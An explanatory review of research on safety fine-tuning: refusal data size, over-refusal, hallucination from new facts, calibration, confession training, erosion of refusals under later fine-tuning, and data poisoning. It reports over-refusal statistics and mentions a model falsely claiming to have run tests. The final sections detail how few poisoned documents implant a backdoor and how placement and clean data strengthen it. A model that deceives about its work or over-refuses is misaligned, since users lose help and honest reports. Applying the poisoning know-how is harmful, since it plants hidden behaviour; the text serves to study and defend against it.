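A larger safety dataset can be worse than a smaller one. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with 41,000 harmful requests and had a reasoning model answer each one by working through a written safety policy. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers kept 1,000 top-scoring examples, balanced across topics and sources. They compared these with SafeChain, an existing set of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four tests for two small reasoning models.

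| Training data | Examples | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 36% | 45% |
| SafeChain, random sample | 1,000 | 66% | 67% |
| SafeChain, all | 40,000 | 71% | 71% |
| STAR-1, medium scores | 1,000 | 76% | 84% |
| STAR-1, top scores | 1,000 | 90% | 93% |

Training on 40 times as many SafeChain examples added only 4 or 5 points, while choosing examples with better scores, without increasing their number, added 9 to 14 points. This fits Anthropic's finding that training on 3 million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

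However, part of the lead could come from refusing more requests of every kind. Two models trained on the 1,000 examples answered only 69% of harmless borderline requests. Adding up to 915 harmless variants of the training prompts raised this to 78% but lowered the safety score from 94% to 90%. With these variants included, the method needs closer to 2,000 examples than 1,000.

The best format also depends on the model. Removing the written reasoning from the examples lowered safety by 18.5 points on average in the reasoning models, but ordinary chat models did slightly better without it.

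A model can also learn more from each example if the loss uses more information. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested how many safety examples a developer must include to keep an already safe model safe during later training. With 20 examples, it reports a harmfulness score of 3.5 when the loss compared the model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of a safe reference model, and 31.5 with the ordinary loss, which rewards only the correct token. The ordinary loss needed at least 100 examples to reach a comparable result.

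### More passes over the same refusals

There is very little evidence on whether developers should repeat existing refusal examples or write new ones. A fair test would hold the number of training updates fixed, as Kopiczko and colleagues did for worked reasoning examples. None of the refusal experiments above does this.

López-Ávila and colleagues saved their models after each of 12 epochs and found that longer training often made them less likely to refuse harmless requests but more likely to give unsafe answers. With one mixture of refusals and harmless prompts, over-refusal fell from 25% after four epochs to 13% after 12. By then the model gave unsafe responses on 18.5% of the general safety tests, not far below the original 26%. This may be because the model had narrowed its refusals towards the political requests it was trained on. The trend varied between runs, and using a second random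 seed changed over-refusal by up to eight percentage points.

The same study comes close to testing the effect of duplicated responses. When harmful prompts had failed to produce a usable refusal, the researchers either dropped them or paired them with neutral refusals reused from other examples. If another model had written the answers to the harmless prompts, over-refusal was 25% with reused refusals and 15% with the prompts dropped. If the model itself had written those answers, the rates were 4% with reuse and 5% without. Reuse also added about 8,000 refusals to the training data, so the gap between 25% and 15% may not be due to duplication.

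*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares light and heavy fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Lighter training left the model with more varied responses to explore and led to the best balance between safety and over-refusal. The heaviest version used both six epochs and a higher learning rate, so its result can't be attributed to repetition. Extra passes can also weaken abilities unrelated to safety. In one case in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a model fine-tuned on customer support scored 73% on an instruction-following test after two epochs and 34% after eight.

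A direct test would take little compute. One model could train on 256 refusals eight times each and another on 2,048 refusals once each, with the same harmless data and number of updates. Running this comparison with stock phrases and again with varied wording would show whether repeating an example does any harm beyond that of repeating its opening words.

### Three meanings of honesty

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Non-deception means that the model doesn't make claims its own information contradicts, including claims about its own actions.

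A model can be accurate, well calibrated or honest without being the other two. If it answers half of a set of questions correctly and reports 50% confidence each time, it is well calibrated but not very accurate. A coding model that solves nearly every problem is accurate, but it deceives its user if it reports running tests that it skipped.

### Learning to make things up

Fine-tuning on true facts can make a model state more falsehoods. Suppose a training example pairs the question "Where is Benedict?" with the answer "Hubbard County", but the model learned nothing about Benedict in pretraining. To lower its loss, the model has to produce a name that nothing it learned supports. After enough such examples, it may do the same for other questions it can't answer.

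Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked the base model each question many times, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size containing different kinds of facts. The table shows accuracy on new questions at the best stopping point (five to ten epochs) and after 50 epochs.

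| Facts in the training data | Stopped early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Model always answered correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Model sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Longer training on unknown facts also lowered the model's accuracy on questions that the base model always answered correctly, from 96% with early stopping to 56% after 50 epochs.

Timing mattered because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly. With half known and half unknown facts, accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. It fell to 38.8% by 50 epochs. At the early stopping point, deleting the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference, so merely including them did little harm. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in an equation:

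accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4 percentage points. Learning the known half raises accuracy by nearly as much, but most of that gain comes early in training.

Comparing datasets at the same number of epochs isolates the effect of the kind of fact, while comparing different numbers of epochs changes both repetition and the number of updates. The experiment measured one model's accuracy on short factual questions. It did not test calibration or whether the model asserted things that contradicted its own information.

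Fine-tuning may also reduce accuracy by overwriting facts learned in pretraining. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes models that, when fine-tuned on new people, quickly lost facts about people from pretraining and learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing in the old facts helped only partly. This looks like overwriting rather than a learned habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another possibility, that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman and colleagues found the same harm on types of question that were absent from the training data. A general habit of guessing would explain that well, but overwriting could contribute too. Stopping fine-tuning early should help with all three possible causes.

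### Learning to admit ignorance

A developer can also keep the unknown questions and change their answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know", in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered 56%, with the same accuracy, so the new answers had almost eliminated the decline from longer training.

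Across the test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% at the early stopping point. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, because the model sometimes declined questions it would have answered correctly, which is the honesty counterpart of over-refusal. The experiment measured accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. This is a step towards calibration, but it doesn't measure degrees of confidence.

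Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, trained models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 before answering. The first stage trains a model to estimate how consistent its own answers are. If 15 of 20 sampled answers agree with its most likely answer, the training target is 0.75. This stage doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. A second stage then adjusts the confidence using questions with known answers. If 10 of the 20 samples were correct, the target becomes 0.5.

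With correctness labels for only 1,000 questions in the second stage, the two-stage method achieved about 98% of the result from using labels for all 560,000. The honesty training as a whole used more than those 1,000 examples, because the first stage used the large question set. As with refusals, a few examples had a large effect once the model had most of the ability. On a test of general knowledge outside the training data, the two-stage method also did better than training on correctness labels alone.

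Ni and colleagues measured calibration, or how well confidence tracked correctness. They froze the original weights and trained a small add-on to produce a confidence score. A developer would still have to make the model act on that score, for example by declining to answer when it falls below some threshold.

### Reporting its own mistakes

Training a model to report its own misconduct comes closer to testing deception. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version in which a model reports whether it broke its instructions or took an unintended shortcut. These reports are useful when the final answer looks correct but the model cheated to get it.

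According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers trained GPT-5 with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks and used confession training 25% of the time. In those cases, the model did the task, then reported on its compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, and the training applied to the report instead of the task. The 25% is a share of training, so it can't be compared with a number of refusal examples, and it doesn't show how little confession training would have been enough.

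The relevant measure is whether the confession matches what the model did. A model could score well on this measure while breaking rules as often as before or giving wrong factual answers with too much confidence.

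## What later fine-tuning does to safety training

A few hundred examples of refusals can teach a model to decline harmful requests, but training usually continues. The developer may teach the model code or mathematics, and a customer may then adapt it to a particular business. The loss in this later training covers only the new examples, so it does not rise when refusals get weaker. Nearly every new example also shows an assistant doing what the user asked, which can make the model more compliant in general. The effects of the last dataset are more likely to persist because no later training weakens them.

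### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two safety-tuned chat models for one epoch on harmless data. They used Alpaca and Dolly, which are public sets of everyday instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses with the worst rating.

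| Model | Harmless data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Training for more epochs did not necessarily do so, perhaps because overfitted models also became worse at answering harmful requests. Refusals weakened most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, possibly because the original safety data covered those subjects less well.

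Later open models lose refusals in the same way. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another, with 5,000 examples of each. Averaged over all six orders, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 34% for Llama-3-8B, from 52% to 69% for Mistral-7B and from 2% to 9% for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests that merely look risky also fell, from 72% to 12%. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened its general tendency to refuse, rather than specifically teaching it to help with crimes.

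*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B became substantially less safe after training on school mathematics, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. *DataRx* (2026) finds similar losses in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. This contradicts earlier work, which concluded that users with harmless data for a specific task were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

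These 2026 studies used models released in 2024 or earlier, so they don't give a rate for the newest ones. Among more recent models, Minder and colleagues' small models lost much of their safety after training on chemistry, while Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its reduction in blackmail after training on school mathematics.

### Safety in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that refusals are so easy to lose because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. They compared safety-trained models with the pretrained models they came from, and found that the two assigned different probabilities mainly to those tokens. Further into a harmful answer, both predicted much the same text.

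Even before safety training, a pretrained model usually continues to refuse if its response opens with a refusal. Llama-2-7B, before any safety training, gave harmful responses to 69% of harmful instructions. When researchers started the model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2%. With the same opening, Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85% to 1%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely. The safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B began its responses to 96% of the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

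Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example refusals don't start by giving harmful help and then stop halfway. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately never produces the partly harmful answers that would get a low score.

A simplified calculation shows why a small drop in how often a model opens with a refusal matters. Suppose a model gives harmful help 2% of the time after opening with a refusal and 70% of the time after any other opening. If it always opens with a refusal, the overall rate is 2%. If later training makes it open that way only 80% of the time, the overall rate rises to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 16%.

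Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the model's predictions most for the opening tokens. The loss was highest there because the model was likely to refuse and the training example complied. But a safety-trained model is already likely to comply with a harmless request, so the opening of a harmless example should produce a much smaller update. Shallow safety training therefore explains why refusals are fragile better than it explains why fine-tuning on school mathematics weakens them.

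The depth of safety training also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a version that introduces the examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening of a response, but that resistance doesn't guarantee that refusals will survive further training.

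### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute the fragility to the safety dataset being smaller than the pretraining dataset. They argue that a model trained further on new data tends to return to the behaviour it learned from the larger dataset. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their theorem treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. Worse compression therefore corresponds to a higher loss. For a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller safety dataset and an even smaller amount of new data, the theorem amounts to:

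rise in loss on safety data ≈ (size of pretraining data ÷ size of safety data) × rise in loss on pretraining data

The relationship holds only up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare it to two springs joined end to end, with a larger dataset corresponding to a stiffer spring. The same force acts on both springs, but the less stiff one stretches further.

Suppose a model is trained on 10 million ordinary documents and 10,000 safety conversations of similar length. If fine-tuning on a customer's data raises the loss on ordinary documents by 0.0002, the loss on safety conversations rises about 1,000 times as much, or 0.2. The probability of an ordinary word then falls from 0.90 to 0.8998, while the probability of the first word of a refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.74. The model writes as well as before but refuses noticeably less often.

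Ji and colleagues tested two predictions of this account. The first was that a model should be easier to train back towards its earlier behaviour than forward to new behaviour. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained the earlier versions on responses from the later ones, and the later versions on responses from the earlier ones. Training backwards gave a lower loss in every comparison, across three models and three datasets, but the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

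The second prediction was that models with more alignment training should lose it faster. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), deeper alignment takes a model further from its stable pretrained state, so the pull back toward that state is stronger. In one test, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive but lost that positivity faster at first, then more slowly. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

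There are several reasons to doubt that elasticity explains erosion by harmless data:

- The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the data together, so the order of the data has no effect. It therefore can't explain why the last dataset has an advantage.
- It also assumes that the new data is much smaller than the safety data. A customer's dataset can easily be as large as the safety dataset, or larger.
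- The film-review test used data that directly opposed the earlier training. A model that has thoroughly learned to write positive reviews has a high loss on negative ones, so its first updates are large. It would change quickly even without any pull from pretraining.
- Tice and colleagues' models did not drift back to their earlier misalignment rates during harmless fine-tuning.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends on an assumed distribution of data and that they have not tested elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

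Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an alternative in which the size of the pretraining dataset does not appear. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a push from the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current behaviour. In a simplified case, where training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others, the rebound is:

rebound = −a × Σqᵢ² + (1 − a) × Σrⱼ²

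Here, *a* is the probability that the model's response will be safe. Each qᵢ is the probability of one possible next token among safe responses, and each rⱼ is the same for unsafe responses. A negative rebound makes safe responses less likely.

If every safe response opens with the same token, Σqᵢ² is 1. If ten openings are equally likely, it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. With a at 0.95, the first term is −0.95 for the single opening and −0.095 for the ten. A model that always refuses with the same phrase should therefore be easier to make compliant again than one with varied refusals. Huang and colleagues' experiments with more and less varied data were consistent with this. Stock phrases may make refusals less durable, as well as causing the over-refusal that Kim and Kim found.

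The formula also predicts a rebound in the other direction. When a is close to zero, the rebound is positive, so a thoroughly misaligned model should be easy to push back towards safety. An explanation based only on a pull towards pretraining predicts this symmetry less directly.

### Safety data first or last

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of order by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the same safety and capability data in both orders, with three random seeds per experiment. The three safety tasks, none of which involved refusals, were labelling statements as toxic or not, answering questions that invite social stereotypes, and responding to criticism of an unsafe remark.

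The table shows scores on each safety task after both stages of training. In each cell, the first score is from training on the safety data first, and the second is from training on it last.

| Safety task | With science questions | With five-choice common-sense questions | With yes/no common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity labels | 84%, 91% | 87%, 90% | 53%, 91% |
| Stereotype questions | 55%, 98% | 51%, 98% | 84%, 98% |
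| Responses to criticism | 94%, 98% | 97%, 97% | 93%, 99% |

Putting safety data last was at least as good as putting it earlier in every case, and sometimes much better. Recency alone doesn't explain the results, because on average safety performance fell by 18 percentage points after training on a capability task, while capability performance fell by only 4 points after training on a safety task.

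Ung and colleagues suggest that this is because training on two of the three safety tasks left the model in a sharper region of the loss landscape. Sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, but they had only six tasks to compare. Task format probably mattered too, since training on yes/no questions harmed toxicity labelling most, and both tasks require a choice between two answers. This fits Kwapong's finding that networks forget more when old and new tasks share outputs, as refusing and complying do.

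The order of harmless datasets also matters. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, fine-tuning on science questions raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate by 5 points when they came first. When they came after code and summaries, they raised it by a further 13 or 22 points, depending on the order of those two. The effect of a customer's data may therefore depend on how earlier customers or developers trained the model.

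### Mixing safety data into later training

A developer who can't put safety training last can mix safety examples into the later data. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 by adding refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset to Alpaca. After fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of response to 31.8% of harmful instructions. The rate was 21.8% with 250 added examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Mixing helped, but quadrupling the number of examples brought no further improvement, and the rate stayed well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

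Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, got much better results with replay. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it on a new task while replaying some of the same safety examples, equal in number to 5% of the new data. Their method, dark experience replay, keeps the model's token scores on the replayed examples close to what they were before the new training. The table gives attack success rates after each task.

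| Method during later training | School mathematics | Film-review sentiment | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Learning without forgetting, no safety data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The cost in task performance was small. With replay, accuracy in mathematics fell from 24.8% to 22.0%, for example.

Replay increased the total amount of safety data, but the mathematics run replayed only 250 examples, all from the 10,000 the model had already seen. This small increase is unlikely to explain a drop from 66.0% to 0.5%, so the timing of the examples and the method of training on them probably mattered much more.

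The model may not need to see refusals again. Learning without forgetting (the last row of the table) keeps the model's internal activations on the customer's own data close to those of the original safety-trained model. It was nearly as effective as replay, so much of replay's benefit may come from limiting how far the model changes. However, when Alssum and colleagues added harmful examples to the mathematics data, learning without forgetting stopped working once those examples made up 20% of the data, while dark experience replay continued to work.

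Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the two parts of replay separately and together. They mixed 500 safety examples (350 refusals and 150 helpful answers to harmless requests) into each set of 5,000 task examples. One version trained the model directly on those responses, another only kept the model's token scores close to their original values, and a third did both. The table shows averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on 250 harmless prompts.

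| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Train on safe responses | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Match original scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Matching the original scores preserved each model's existing behaviour, including Mistral's compliance with about half of harmful requests. Training on safe responses made both models refuse more requests than they originally had, both harmful and harmless. On a harder set of harmless prompts, Mistral's over-refusal rose from 13% to 66%. Matching therefore suits a developer who is satisfied with a model's current behaviour. A developer who wants to make an unsafe model safer needs to train it on safe responses and check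 for over-refusal.

All the replay methods used the same examples, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training signal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran a control with the same number of updates but no training on the safety examples, and its rates were within 3.3 points of those for ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller test, they still used 500 replay examples but raised the share of harmless ones from 30% to 50%. Mistral's over-refusal on the harder prompts fell by 11 to 15 points, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

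The models' task scores were similar with and without replay, so a customer who tests a model only on the task it was adapted for could miss both the loss of safety and the over-refusal.

Internal measurements can also mislead, since similarity to the original model is a poor measure of safety if the original was unsafe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in each model's activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts. In Mistral, matching the original scores left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, while training on safe responses lowered the similarity to 0.72. Yet the model trained on safe responses complied with far fewer harmful requests.

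Mixing in general safety data can also fail when the new data teaches a habit that is appropriate in one setting and harmful in another. For instance, giving full details may suit a research question but not a question about someone's private life. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training four models on well-behaved examples from a research setting made them behave worse in a privacy-sensitive one. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the new data by four to one. The safety examples probably need to cover the setting where the habit causes harm.

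Liu and colleagues found that replaying general pretraining text protected a model's predictions on web text. But web text contains few refusals, so replaying it may do little to preserve the model's refusals.

### Robust or only recent

Ung and colleagues' models scored about 98% on stereotype questions right after training on them, but training on one more dataset reduced this to between 51% and 55% in two of three cases. Placing safety data last doesn't prevent such a drop if someone later trains the model again.

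Still, later training doesn't necessarily erase everything. Ung and colleagues added a third stage that retrained the models on the safety task, and found that 5% of the original safety data restored nearly all of the lost performance, with only a minor loss on the capability task. They kept the number of updates fixed, so the models saw each of those examples more often than they would have with the full dataset.

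Huang and colleagues found that after later fine-tuning had weakened models' safe behaviour, the models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. They call this the rehearsal priming effect and attribute it to changes that earlier training leaves in the distribution of possible responses. These changes may be hard to see in the model's ordinary behaviour. They found the same pattern with emergent misalignment and with the sentiment of generated text. If the effect also applies to unwanted behaviour, a model might quickly relearn misbehaviour that safety training had suppressed.

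This makes safety training easy to refresh, but it doesn't protect anyone who uses the model before the refresh. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can replay safety data during that training or add a short safety stage afterwards, then check for over-refusal before release. It can't do this for a model whose weights customers download and train themselves. For those models, the relevant measure is how much safe behaviour remains after further training with no safety data.

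## How many poisoned examples it takes, and where they fall

It is hard to measure how much refusal data a model needs, because web text also contains refusals and post-training usually adds more. Data poisoning experiments avoid this problem by adding examples of an unwanted behaviour that appears nowhere else in the training data, then measuring how often the model shows it. The behaviour is usually a backdoor, meaning that it should appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also trained models without the poisoned documents. These models never showed the unwanted behaviour on any prompt, so any such behaviour in the poisoned models must come from the added documents.

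### 250 documents in models of four sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the pretraining text. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

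The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. They tested no amounts in between, so the threshold for this behaviour could be anywhere from 101 to 250.

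The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The poisoned documents therefore made up 0.00016% of that model's training tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
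| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20 while the attack worked about equally well. But the larger models were also trained on more clean text, and larger models may need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, which could have hidden a real effect of dilution. To isolate the effect of clean text, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The amount of clean text again made little difference, though this comparison covers only a fourfold range.

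The researchers found the same pattern with another behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with poisoned examples making up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though the runs with lower shares had seen much more clean text by then.

### The fitted curve

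Fine-tuning is cheap enough to test a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with one pass over each. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They summarised the results with a fitted curve:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

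Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For 50 poisoned examples, 0.9^50 is about 0.00515. Among 1,000 examples, the predicted rate is 0.002^0.00515, or 97%. Among 100,000, it is 0.00002^0.00515, or 95%. Cutting the poisoned share from 5% to 0.05% lowers the predicted rate by only two percentage points.

| Poisoned examples | Predicted success among 1,000 | Predicted success among 100,000 |
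|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 2% |
| 20 | 47% | 27% |
| 50 | 97% | 95% |

The table also shows why the count is only nearly constant. When there are barely enough poisoned examples, the amount of clean data makes a substantial difference. The number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. According to the curve, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples.

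The shape of the curve is more reliable than its exact values. The printed curve reaches 80% at 32 examples among 1,000 and at 37 among 100,000, well below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed. Rounding could explain the difference. If the true constant were 0.94 instead of 0.9, the curve would reach 80% at 54 and 63 examples, and its predictions for 50 examples would drop to 75% and 61%. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas could fit the same data.

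The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

Souly and colleagues ran a similar experiment on refusals, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again had little effect, but the added examples were ordinary harmless instructions. The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding more refusals would have weakened the attack.

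### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on number lists written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt included the same cue. After training on only 5,000 of these lists, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the unmodified model, with no cue in the prompts, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the cue was present and never when it was absent.

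More training doesn't explain the difference. When trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many updates as the full mixture required, the model still gave no German answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists tell the model what to associate with German. In the poisoned data, the cue and the number task always appear together, so the model can link German to the task and ignore the cue. The clean lists show the same task without the cue or any influence from German, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. They express this in a simplified formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

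L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking German with the task and with the cue. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the result for 5,000 poisoned examples alone is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples (q = 1) raises this to 0.76.

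The formula also implies a minimum number of poisoned examples, because unlimited clean data can't raise L above n_p/(n_p + c). In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones. Once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again, which the formula doesn't predict.

Clarke and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned examples while keeping the total at 30,000. The model answered in German 0% of the time when all the data was clean, 59% when 30% was poisoned, and 0% when all of it was poisoned. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own could therefore conclude that it is harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

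The effect depends on the type of clean data, and it disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment, each poisoned example had a matching refusal without the trigger, which may have provided the same kind of contrast. Without those refusals, an attack might need a different number of poisoned examples.

### Batch density and repetition

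When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Pythia's batches held 1,024 sequences, so 1,024 poisoned sequences are spread over about ten batches if they make up 10% of each batch, but over only two if they make up 50%. The effect was clear only at densities this high, which an attacker is unlikely to achieve in real pretraining data.

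Repeating examples also adds training updates. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that the success of an attack on reasoning models increased with the number of epochs. But with more epochs, the model sees more poisoned examples in total as well as more repeats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. An attack doesn't always need many distinct examples. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught small models hidden responses with a few dozen distinct sequences for each response, repeated until they made up about 0.003% of the training tokens. Neither experiment compares repeated examples with the same number of new ones.

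### Placement at the start or end

In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples evenly through fine-tuning or put them all at the start or end.

| Placement | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | Most effective | Most effective |
| All at the end | Effective with about 100 or more | Largely ineffective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

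When the learning rate fell during training, late poisoned examples failed because the final updates were too small. Early examples produced large updates, but later training on clean data gradually removed their effect. After about 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Each placement used the same number of poisoned examples, so the comparison separates position from dose, but not from concentration. In the early and late conditions, the 100 poisoned examples and their 100 matching refusals filled six or seven batches of 32. When mixed evenly, the poisoned examples could contribute to nearly 100 separate updates. If the number of updates matters, mixing them evenly had an advantage unrelated to being early or late.

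Pretraining gave a different result on position. Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through and almost at the end, then trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, so the amount of clean text seen beforehand made no visible difference. But four batches contain about 4,100 examples, so the test could miss a difference of a few dozen examples.

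### The unexplained 20-example result

One finding from the Llama experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Souly and colleagues report that, even with a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Because only the order of the clean and poisoned data differed, they conclude that training on harmless data first must have made the backdoor harder to learn, though they have no good explanation for why. They also found that late poisoning took fewer poisoned examples after about 1,000 clean examples than after about 10,000, which supports this conclusion.

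The result also conflicts with other parts of the same paper, which describe early placement as mostly ineffective with both 1,000 and 10,000 total examples. The paper does not explain how 20 early examples could still work after thousands of clean ones if larger numbers usually did not.

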